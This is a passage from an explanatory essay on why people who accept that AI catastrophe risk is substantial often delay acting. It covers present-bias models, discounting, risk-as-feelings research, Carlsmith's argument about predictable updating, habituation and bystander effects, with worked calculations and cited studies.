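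But 10% isn't a tiny probability. Bengio says that even 5% is too high for the comparison with Pascal, and that the case for precautions doesn't depend on treating the loss as infinite. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" (Lewis, 2023) suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold for calling a probability Pascalian, since people routinely guard against risks that small without being called gullible. For example, a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights, but pilots still plan before each flight for an engine failure during take-off.

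The title *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* sums up a better version of the worry ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Even when a danger is large, any one person may have only a small chance of averting it, and her own decision should depend on that chance. An act that lowers the risk by one in a billion is a thousand times below Lewis's threshold.

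Lewis answers that almost any worthwhile precaution looks negligible if you divide it into small enough parts. By Lewis's rough estimate, crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, but doing so every day for sixty years carries about a 16% chance. It makes more sense to judge the habit than the single crossing, and to judge a joint effort as a whole before considering one person's share. If 10,000 people could together cut a 10% risk to 9%, it would be odd to call each of them a victim of Pascal's mugging. This doesn't prove that any of them should join, because they might do more good elsewhere. But that objection is about whether the work is worth the effort, which people can argue about in the ordinary way.

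### How to tell reasoned inaction from biased inaction

Someone who has thought hard can give any of these five reasons, but so can someone who just wants to be left alone. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make them act. Someone who is waiting for information can usually say what information. If she says "I would change my work if an AI system finished a month-long research project without help", other people can check whether that has happened. They can't check an answer like "I would act once it was obviously dangerous", because the person who gave it can always decide that the danger isn't obvious yet. A selfish person may truthfully answer that only a better salary would make her act, which is also a reason, though not an admirable one.

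Whether people take the easy actions also helps show whether they have decided not to do more or have never reached a decision. Most of the reasons above count against demanding actions, such as giving up a career. They hardly count against spending an evening reading the best critics of the AI risk argument, or an hour writing to a representative. Someone who turns down the career change but does the reading has probably made a decision. Someone who takes none of these actions may never have reached one, although she might sincerely think that letters are useless.

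Finally, we can ask whether they treat comparable risks alike. *Making Sense of the Death Race* reports that engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. A 10% chance is 10,000 times as high. That is a good comparison for a company or a government, which can decide whether an AI system is released, but it is less fair to an individual, who can't. Seat belts and house insurance are poor comparisons too, because they mostly protect the person who pays for them. Better comparisons are other problems where one person's contribution is tiny. Someone who votes for the sake of strangers or flies less because of climate change, but says that one person can't make any difference to AI, should be able to explain what is different. She may well have an explanation, for example that she knows roughly what a flight does to the climate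 but has no idea which work on AI would help.

The machine-learning researcher who puts the risk at 10% and has changed nothing could do well or badly on these tests. Suppose she says she would move to safety work if she found a suitable project, but in two years she hasn't looked for one or spoken to anybody who works on safety. She votes in every election and gives to a malaria charity, so she isn't selfish and doesn't dismiss small contributions in general. She has named a condition and avoided finding out whether it holds, which looks much more like procrastination than a considered decision not to act.

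Suppose instead that she spent a month on the arguments, talked to three safety researchers and concluded that her skills would add little. She gives to the malaria charity because she is more confident that it works, and she has written down which results would make her reconsider. She might be wrong, but she has reasons for not acting on the arguments. A deadline or a friend's reminder might get her to act if she were only putting things off, but in this case she would need new evidence or a project that could use her skills.

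## Why do people put off acting against a harm that lies ahead?

People may care less about a harm when it is far off. Economists call this discounting, and someone who discounts heavily may decide that a precaution isn't worth the trouble. People also delay because of present bias, the extra weight they give to burdens they face today, which can stop even someone who has sincerely decided to act. The employees who planned to save more for retirement and then didn't are a likely example.

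Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, uses two choices about massages to distinguish quasi-hyperbolic discounting from ordinary discounting at a constant rate. The first is between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour. The second is between 15 minutes in a week and 20 minutes in a week and an hour. Someone who chooses the shorter massage now but the longer one next week can't be discounting at a constant rate, because the extra wait is an hour both times.

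The standard model of this behaviour, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, goes back to a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak, and Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to saving. A person judges a plan by

U = u(0) + β Σ δᵗ u(t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

U is how good the whole plan looks today. u(0) is how pleasant or unpleasant today will be, and u(t) is the same for the day, week or year t periods ahead. δ (delta) is the ordinary discount factor, which applies once for every period of waiting. If δ is 0.97 a year, next year counts 97% as much as today, and ten years from now counts 74% as much. β (beta) measures present bias. It reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now by the same proportion, whether it happens tomorrow or in fifty years. When β is 1, only ordinary discounting is left.

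A β of 0.7 is enough to produce the massage reversal. A 20-minute massage in an hour feels like 14 minutes (0.7 × 20), so a 15-minute massage now seems better. When people choose a week ahead, β reduces the value of both massages, to 10.5 and 14 minutes, so the longer one seems better.

### How one week's delay becomes a year's

Suppose someone has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, so she gives future effort 70% of the weight she gives effort today, however far off it is. She has an unpleasant task that would take 10 units of effort today, and the effort grows by 10% each week she waits. Next week the task will take 11 units, which feels like 7.7 today, so she puts it off. When next week comes, doing the task would take 11 units, while the 12.1 it would take a week later feels like 8.5, so she puts it off again. After ten weeks the task takes 26 units, and after a year about 1,420.

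Suppose a task takes effort c now, and each week of waiting increases that effort by a fraction r. A person who gives later effort a weight of β relative to present effort compares c now with β(1 + r)c next week. She delays whenever β(1 + r) is below 1. This condition doesn't depend on c, so she keeps delaying however large the task grows. If β is 0.7, she starts only if waiting adds at least 43% a week.

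She means it when she says she will do it next week. If she had to choose today between doing the task in week ten or week eleven, she would choose week ten, because β discounts the effort equally in both weeks and the task takes less effort in week ten. She changes her mind only when week ten arrives.

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), call such a person naive, because she has present bias but doesn't expect to have it next week. A sophisticated person has the same bias and knows it. She realises that next week she will want to put the task off again, so she can't count on doing it then. In the example, waiting three weeks still feels slightly better to her than acting now (0.7 × 13.3 = 9.3), but waiting four feels worse (10.2). With a deadline a year away, she can reason backwards from it and will never wait more than three weeks, while the naive person waits until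 the deadline. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore conclude that when a task's costs are immediate, a small present bias can do severe harm only to naive people.

"Doing It Now or Later" finds the opposite problem with activities that are rewarding at once, which people do too soon if they don't foresee their own lapses in self-control. Foreseeing those lapses makes the problem worse, since someone who expects to give in next week anyway has less reason to hold out today. That might apply to releasing a profitable AI system early, although the paper models individuals, not companies.

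Knowing that you procrastinate may help less than the theory implies. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, sorted people by whether they were aware of their tendency to procrastinate and had them do a tedious task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants, who were aware of it, did the task significantly later than the naive ones. This result contradicts the theory in a direct test, but it doesn't refute the theory, because it comes from one experiment with a new way of sorting people.

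A sophisticated person, who knows that she will be tempted, may do better by limiting her own choices. In Laibson's 1997 paper, a saver who expects to be tempted to spend has a reason to hold assets she can't sell quickly. A researcher who keeps postponing a month of reading about AI risk could promise a colleague a written summary by a fixed date, or use a planning technique that psychologists have found to reduce delay.

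### How strong is present bias?

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combines 220 estimates of β, a measure of present bias, from 28 articles. In these experiments, people divide money between an earlier and a later date, and usually get more in total if they wait. They show present bias if they favour the earlier date more strongly when it is today than when it is some weeks away. In another version, they divide boring tasks instead of money.

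The average β was about 0.95. It was close to 1 for money, which means almost no present bias, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. One explanation for the difference is that people don't have to spend money when they receive it. A participant who gets $20 today may spend it next month, but she can't do today's boring task next month.

These averages could exaggerate the bias if researchers or journals hold back results in which people favour the future. Small studies give noisy results, so some should find this by chance. Imai and colleagues found signs that a modest number of such results were missing. After correction, their β was still about 1 for money and rose to 0.90–0.93 for effort, but one correction method gave 0.99 for effort, which is practically no bias. The effort figures come from only nine studies.

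*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) included 86 studies, with experiments of every design, and found stronger present bias. Its corrected β for money is 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For everything else, β is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no evidence of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards that people consume. An earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), found stronger bias among adults in general than among university students, who supply many of the estimates.

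The last column of this table puts these estimates into the rule from the worked example.

| Meta-analysis | Type of reward or cost | β | A naive person keeps delaying if each wait adds less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | about 1 | (no delay) |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.90–0.93 | 8–11% |
| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.938 | 7% |
| Cheung and colleagues | Everything except money | 0.750 | 33% |

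Few precautions become more expensive that fast. Even a cost that doubles every year grows by only 1.3% a week, so a naive person with a β of 0.98 would put it off for ever, and it hardly matters whether the true β is 0.75 or 0.93. The simple model seems to predict too much delay, because most people eventually get round to most things. For example, almost all the Ontario homeowners who picked up a radon kit used it. Real costs go up and down, and people get reminders, deadlines and free afternoons, which the worked example leaves out.

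Present bias may be stronger when the immediate consequence is certain. In *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days in advance and once when the work was about to start. Their present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain. This is a working paper, but the finding is relevant to AI, where people usually know that acting will take effort but can never be sure it will help.

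### How much of this applies to AI?

Ordinary discounting, which gives a harm less weight the further away it is, explains less of the delay than it used to, because forecasts of AI progress have shortened. At 3% a year, a harm 50 years away keeps 23% of its weight, while a harm 5 years away keeps 86%. A harm in 2042, the median date in AI Impacts' survey for machines that outperform people at every task, keeps 62%.

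Discounting was a weak reason to put off acting even for a harm 50 years away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, such a harm keeps 23% of its weight, so if AI killed 8 billion people then, it would still count as much as 1.8 billion deaths now. To give a harm five years away only a tenth of its full weight, someone would have to discount at about 58% a year, and if they did so consistently, they would turn down a safe investment paying 50% a year. Present bias doesn't explain the delay either. Even if it cuts the weight of everything in the future to 70% (β = 0.7), a harm five years away keeps 60% of its full weight after the 3% discount.

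A person who procrastinates is choosing between acting this week and acting next week, not between acting and never acting, and one week makes very little difference. Suppose a precaution would protect her against a danger that falls evenly over the next five years. Waiting a week gives up one of 260 weeks of protection. With a β of 0.9, a naive person waits unless that lost week is worth more than 11% of the effort, so she would keep postponing the precaution even if the full five years of protection were worth 28 times the effort. If the danger falls evenly over twenty years, she would postpone something worth 115 times the effort. Shorter forecasts therefore reduce procrastination, but people can still put off precautions worth many times the effort.

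Acting on AI risk also has no known deadline. A tax return is due on a certain day, and the naive person in the example finally does her task when she has to. Nobody can tell a researcher or a legislator when it will be too late to act, and they might find out only after that point has passed.

Procrastination could explain why the machine-learning researcher who puts the risk at 10% has never looked into safety work. One way to test this is to ask her in January to pick a week in March to do it. If she gladly picks one, then moves it when March comes though nothing else has changed, she probably has present bias. If she won't pick a week at all, the reason is more likely to be something else.

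These experiments differ greatly from work on AI risk, however. In half of the studies with estimates, the longest wait was 56 days or less. The participants also did boring tasks for their own pay, while the benefits of work on AI risk go mostly to other people. None of the experiments measured a person's β for other people's welfare, which might be higher or lower than her β for her own.

### Do distant events seem more abstract?

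Another popular explanation for delay is that people think about the distant future too abstractly to be moved by it. This comes from construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or happening to other people. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the theory with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think about celebrating the couple's love, and the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe in 2040 would seem too abstract for people to change their plans this week.

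Hundreds of published experiments appeared to support the theory, and a 2015 meta-analysis found a medium-sized effect, but the theory has not held up well since. Calderon and colleagues repeated two of the classic experiments and adapted them to the other two kinds of distance, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. The original experiment on time had found an effect of d = 0.92, meaning that the average person thinking about the distant future thought more abstractly than 82% of those thinking about the near future. The replication found d = 0.08, or 53%, where 50% would be no effect. Distance in space and unlikelihood had effects of 0.04 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly, but that result disappeared once the researchers allowed for how positive the answer options sounded.

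The problem extends beyond two experiments. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies from this literature failed to replicate when repeated with samples 2.5 times the original size.

Calderon and colleagues measured how people describe actions, not what they do, so distance could still affect behaviour in some other way. People may also find a future catastrophe hard to picture for reasons unrelated to its date. But the claim that the public ignores AI risk because it is "psychologically distant" relies on a theory whose central prediction has little remaining support, so advice to make the risk feel "closer" needs better evidence.

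### Voters who reward relief and not preparation

Governments delay too, and part of the reason may be that voters don't reward preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after disasters. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party's vote share rose by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences, gained the party no detectable votes.

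Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. These figures are averages for the projects the government chose, and an additional project might have prevented less. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparation and $3.05 billion on relief.

Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that impatience doesn't explain how voters behaved, despite the word "myopic" in the paper's title. If voters thought only about the recent past, spending in the year before an election should have mattered more than spending over three years, and it didn't. Nor did voters reward preparation projects that began and finished within one presidential term. They may simply have liked receiving money, since they rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation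 for lost crops, but not relief for the community as a whole, such as grants for clearing debris.

If so, the prospects for AI policy are poor for a reason that has little to do with time. Inspecting AI systems or negotiating a treaty about them protects everyone, but nobody receives money from it. Voters might thank a government for compensating people who lost their jobs to AI but give it no credit for preventing an accident they never heard about.

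Later research is more encouraging. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who think people oppose spending on preparation because they lack information about its advantages or misunderstand them, not because they lack personal experience with disasters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators underestimate how much the public cares about preparation. Voters could well support preparation when asked and still forget it when they vote, as they seem to do with AI regulation. A politician who wants credit for preparing would then have to tell voters what the money bought, because they are unlikely to notice a flood that didn't happen.

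## Why does a danger one believes in often not feel real until it is visible?

Someone can expect a catastrophe within ten years and feel no more afraid than a person who has never heard of it, because estimating a danger and fearing it are partly separate reactions. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that the two have different causes, and that when they conflict, people often act on the feeling.

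An estimate of danger should depend on how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be, but fear depends much less on probability. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. They offered $1 when the chance of losing was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a brief, painful electric shock, they offered $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. This is probably because people picture the shock in much the same way however likely it is. If fear of AI works like this, a researcher who raises her estimate of a catastrophe from 1% to 10% may feel no more afraid.

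She may also feel nothing at either figure, because fear depends on being able to picture the harm. Flood insurance sells badly even with heavy subsidies, but people buy it more often if they have been through a flood or know someone who has. This is true even when comparing people who think another flood is equally likely, so the experience does more than change their estimates. An AI catastrophe is harder to picture than a flood. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that nuclear war made him think of charred cities, while AI risk made him think of "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. He asked a colleague at his research institute how to picture AI killing everyone, and the colleague suggested "whirling knives".

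People also tend not to feel afraid until a threat is close. Students in one study could earn $1 by telling a joke to their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. When the time came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds. In a second version, some students first watched a frightening film clip, and only 6% of them agreed to tell a joke, compared with 33% of the others. These are small studies of a mild fear, but they suggest that people can calmly agree to something that will scare them later. The students knew when the class would be, but nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would happen, so people may not feel afraid in time for the fear to be useful.

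Feelings can also exaggerate a danger. Loewenstein and colleagues mention public alarm about cyanide in Chilean grapes, a danger experts thought inconsequential. So how much fear people feel about AI doesn't show how large the danger is.

### Learning from descriptions and from experience

How people learn about a rare danger affects how much weight they give it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between gambles. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to find out what it paid, before choosing one for real money.

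In one problem the students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the description, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. The median number of clicks across the problems was 15, about seven per button, and someone who clicks seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a one-in-ten loss (0.9⁷). All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its probability implied chose the risky button, while six of the 13 who saw it at least that often did. Recent clicks also mattered more than earlier ones. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the choices and the first half 59%.

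Psychologists disagree about what this shows. Barron and Ursino (2013) explain in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that Fox and Hadar attributed the difference to sampling error, in which students underrated rare outcomes because they had seldom seen them. That dispute matters for theories of choice but hardly at all for AI risk, because nobody has seen human extinction happen. This would be true even if the danger were very high, since nobody would be left to learn from the first case.

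*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) uses the same distinction to explain why global warming had not frightened most people. Few Americans had noticed serious harm from it themselves, so they had to rely on statistics, which rarely produce fear. Climate scientists were more worried, partly because some had seen the effects in the Arctic and partly because they were trained to trust statistics. Weber expected the public to become more worried once the damage was obvious, though perhaps too late.

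Experience can sometimes be a good guide to risk. One of Weber's examples is a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents who read that figure may refuse the vaccine, while doctors who have given it thousands of times without trouble recommend it. A programmer who has used AI every day for three years without an accident is in some ways like these doctors, because she has good evidence that today's systems seldom cause her serious harm. But the doctors will keep giving the same vaccine, whereas she will be using a different AI system in a year, and her evidence may not apply to it.

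### Believing one thing and reacting to another

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler invented the word "alief" for an automatic response that can contradict what a person believes. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) opens with the Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway over the Grand Canyon. A visitor can be sure that the glass will hold but still tremble and want to get off. Gendler describes alief as a cluster of associations that combines a representation of the situation, a feeling about it and an impulse to act. The person's surroundings or state of mind can trigger all three together, and they can affect behaviour without the person deciding anything.

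AI risk may produce the reverse of the Skywalk reaction. A worried researcher believes that AI could cause a disaster, but she sees no sign of danger in her office, colleagues or salary, and she responds to them as she did before.

Habit can have the same effect without any strong feeling. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Ben, who learns from an email that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He realises at once that he needs another route, but on each of the next two days he drives towards the bridge, and he forgets to allow extra time for the journey. One could say that Ben believes the bridge is closed but keeps forgetting, or that he only half believes it. In either case, a note on the steering wheel would probably help him more than another email.

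### Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry

Carlsmith noticed that when a new AI system comes out, many people try it and become much more worried about AI. That makes sense if the system surprised them, but people who expected it to be that good have learned little, so they should have been about as worried beforehand. Carlsmith himself had expected language models to improve quickly and still felt shocked when he used them.

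His argument uses a rule of probability. A consistent person's credence (the probability they give to something) equals the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. If they expected new evidence to raise their credence on average, they would already have a reason to raise it.

A rise in confidence can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election should expect to be 100% sure after reading tomorrow's newspaper. The 1% chance of a fall to zero balances the 99% chance of a small rise.

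Carlsmith's main example uses GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. You should now put the risk at 42% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1). Your estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero.

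Now suppose that you can't imagine how a scary GPT-6 would affect you, so you guess that your credence in a catastrophe would be 20% if it arrived. Your credence today is then only 18% (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1). The system arrives, as you expected, and your credence rises to 50%. Suppose you had agreed beforehand that, if it arrived, you would sell someone a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. That would have seemed a good deal, because you expected the ticket to be worth $20. You now think it is worth $50.

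The rule also limits how much you should expect your worry to grow. If your credence is p and the chance that it will reach k times p is c, those cases alone contribute at least c × kp to the average of your future credences. That average has to be p, so c can't be more than 1/k. This holds even if your credence would later fall again, because the average would still have to be p if you stopped looking at the evidence as soon as your credence reached kp.

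Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore give at most a 50% chance to ever raising that estimate to 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 10%. The chance of reaching 10% should be lower still unless every other path ends in certainty that there is no danger. Carlsmith also considers an estimate of one in five million from the philosopher David Thorstad, who has since called it too generous and doubts that such estimates make much sense. Someone who really believed that figure should give at most a one in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. The same limit applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of a catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance to ever becoming only 99% sure.

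People often break these limits without noticing. A sceptic might put the risk below one in a thousand and say that only a paper in a leading scientific journal would raise it above 1%. But if the sceptic sees even a 10% chance of such a paper, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.01). Carlsmith made a similar mistake in a 2021 report. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which together imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI is built (0.05 ÷ 0.65). On reflection, he expected that machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him much more than an 8% risk would, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

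The median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys also doubled. A consistent researcher should have given at most a 50% chance that her own estimate would ever double. Researchers who doubled their estimates while AI improved about as fast as they expected were probably too calm before. The rise in the median doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because a group's median isn't one person's estimate and new evidence may have justified the rise.

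### When rising worry is reasonable

People who think a danger is unlikely should usually expect to worry less over time, because they expect the evidence to show that they are right. Carlsmith describes an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so after a mile. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate of the risk will then rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive.

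Many moderate views about AI have this structure. Someone may think that human-level AI will probably arrive, and that the risk is small if it does and almost zero otherwise. They should expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches and less worried once it has proved safe. If a danger exists only when some event happens, and the event has probability q, then learning that it will happen multiplies the probability of the danger by 1/q. This factor is 1.25 for the waterfall and about 1.5 for Carlsmith's 65%, which turns 5% into 8%. A jump from 5% to 50% when human-level AI arrives would need another explanation.

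The example also assumes that nobody can tell a big waterfall from a small one until the boat is very close. With AI, there should be some earlier clues, such as whether tests catch systems deceiving people, or whether researchers learn how the systems work. People who see reassuring clues might reasonably worry less even as more powerful AI approaches.

Some of Carlsmith's readers object that beliefs about slow-moving processes can rationally move in the same direction for years. Forecasters of interest rates, for example, may have to learn the long-run trend from the same data they are trying to predict, so they can err in the same direction several times in a row. Those errors look predictable afterwards, but the forecasters couldn't have predicted them at the time. This is a good reason not to call someone irrational merely because their worry has risen three years running. But the objection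 doesn't excuse people who can say now that they will be more worried next year, and who expect nothing that would surprise them.

Real people are also much less consistent than the mathematics requires. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others he can hardly remember why he was worried. A consistent person could swing between 20% and 30% once or twice, but the chance of ten complete swings up and back is below half a percent. Grace suggests that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their numbers depend on which part they are thinking about. If so, someone who wants a usable estimate should average several made on different days. And someone who finds that an old estimate was far too low should correct it rather than stay low for the sake of consistency.

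### Is a lack of fear evidence?

A person who accepts an argument but feels nothing may be right to trust that lack of feeling. Carlsmith grants that people who don't feel or act on what they say they believe should stop and wonder why, and that anyone urging them to ignore their gut may be trying to bypass a useful defence. Scott Alexander relies on a similar suspicion when he defends ignoring convincing arguments.

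A feeling about a danger is useful evidence only if it would be different if the danger were real. An experienced nurse's unease about a patient is worth taking seriously because she has seen many patients and learned how they fared. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligent AI, so most people would probably feel calm about it whether or not it was dangerous, and their calm is weak evidence that it is safe. A suspicion that the argument for the danger is wrong somewhere is better evidence, because people have plenty of experience with bad arguments and can check the suspicion by looking for the bad step.

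The fear that comes later may not be a good guide to the risk. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith says that whether to trust a later reaction is a judgement call, but for AI he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. He compares a journalist who knows the number of casualties in a war with a soldier who knows what a casualty is. This comparison gives more reason to think that people underestimate how bad a disaster would be than that they underestimate how likely it is. Meeting a frightening AI system that works just as expected might reasonably make someone care more about a 20% risk, but it is less clear why it should raise their estimate to 50%.

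Making the danger feel real can also be harmful. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student writes that he came to feel his own mortality and AI risk viscerally at around the same time. He became depressed, lost motivation to work and put off his exams. He also cared less about helping others and more about saving himself. He examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thinks they improved a little, but not enough to be worth it. He warns that his case may be unusual, because he has a history of obsessive rumination and had other troubles at the time. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel. People like him gain little from vivid fear, and those who already work on AI safety may be better off without it.

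### Getting used to each step

Carlsmith observes that people can be surprisingly unmoved when AI does something they once thought would frighten them. They had imagined it happening in a strange future world, but it happens while they are in the same apartment, wearing the same socks.

People can also get used to changes in the weather. Weber (2010) notes in *What shapes perceptions of climate change?* that personal experience is a poor guide to a change as gradual as global warming. In a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Frances Moore and colleagues compared temperatures across the United States with what people there posted about the weather on social media. People remarked on unusual temperatures at first, and did so less after experiencing them repeatedly in recent years. But the temperatures still seemed to make their posts more negative.

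A shifting sense of normal can hide a large change. If temperatures rise by 0.03 degrees a year and people compare each year with the average of the previous five, every year seems 0.09 degrees warmer than normal. After fifty years the temperature has risen by 1.5 degrees, but the latest year still seems only 0.09 degrees warmer than normal. The same can happen with faster growth. If some ability of AI systems doubled every year and people compared it with the average of the previous two years, it would always seem about 2.7 times better than normal, so they might be impressed each year but no more than the year before.

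It is plausible but unproven that people get used to AI in this way. Weber reports that hazards seem less risky when they are familiar, for example through daily exposure, and many people now use AI every day. On the other hand, AI companies release their systems with names, dates and a lot of publicity, so the changes are easier to notice than a slightly warmer April. The share of people who say AI products make them nervous has also risen, which presumably wouldn't have happened if people were simply getting used to these products.

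Getting used to AI can also be the right response. Some people once thought that a machine that could beat the best human chess players would be close to general intelligence, and they were wrong. Moore's team could at least check whether unusual temperatures still bothered people who had stopped mentioning them. A similar study could track how often people mention a new AI ability in the months after it appears, but it would also have to find out why they stop. They may have learned that the ability is harmless, or forgotten that they ever thought it would matter.

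The machine-learning researcher who puts the risk at 10% could guard against this by writing down her expectations. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI system will complete a month-long research project without help within five years. If it does, she expects to put the risk at 15%, and if it doesn't, at 2.5%, which together give her 10% (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.025). She should then imagine reading about that project in the news and ask herself whether she would put the risk at only 15%. If she thinks the evidence would justify 30%, her estimate today should be 19%. By the time an AI system finishes such a project, she may have watched others finish three-week projects and no longer find it remarkable, but she can still check her notes to see whether what she described has happened and what she once thought it would mean.

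## Do people wait for others, or for a warning event, before they act?

The machine-learning researcher who puts the risk at 10% works among colleagues who seem untroubled, and she may take their calm as a sign that there is little to worry about. They may be drawing the same conclusion from how she behaves. In the best-known experiment on this effect, from 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley filled a room with smoke.

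In one experiment, psychologists asked students to fill out questionnaires and then piped smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three real participants. In five of these groups, nobody reported the smoke even after it had filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and acted independently, at least one of them would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, a lower rate than among students who sat alone.

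In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) recounts that the participants who stayed put said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that people had taken one another's calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. Another possibility is embarrassment. The participants didn't say they had been afraid of looking foolish, but people might hide that fear even from themselves.

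An earlier experiment by the same psychologists suggests that embarrassment isn't the whole explanation. Participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like a severe seizure. Those who believed nobody else could hear it were much more likely to help, and on average they reacted more than three times as fast. The participants couldn't see one another, so they had little reason to worry about looking foolish. Those who thought others could hear the seizure may have assumed somebody else would help, much as many of the researchers Gates interviewed assumed that governments or the leading companies were dealing with AI risk.

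Crowds don't always hold people back. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. Someone stepped in about 90% of the time, and most often when the most bystanders were present. This is weaker evidence against the smoke experiment than it seems, because someone in a large crowd will probably help even if each person is less likely to. A fist fight is also easier to recognize as an emergency than smoke that might be steam. People probably rely on one another most when they can't tell whether anything is wrong, which is the usual situation with AI.

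### When people misjudge what others think

In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. The students in the smoke experiment are an example only if they were privately worried, which they denied. Opinion about climate change is a clearer case. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change and 89% wanted more political action. But *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2024) reports that most people underestimated how willing others were to contribute.

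Willingness to pay varies widely between countries. *Asians more prepared to spend on climate protection than Europeans* (Quecke, 2024) reports that only 40 to 49% of people in the United States, Canada and Russia were willing to give 1% of their income. People there who think most of their fellow citizens wouldn't pay are right, though they may still underestimate how many would. Respondents can also tell an interviewer that they would give the money without having to give it. People who guessed low may have been thinking about what others would really pay, in which case they may not have been far wrong.

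Pluralistic ignorance could also affect people who work on AI. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% might suppose that most of her colleagues put it near zero, even though about half of the respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave at least 10%. Coxon's claim that executives at AI companies express fear only in private, if accurate, describes a similar pattern. Surveys could test for pluralistic ignorance by asking researchers for their own estimate and their guess at the typical colleague's.

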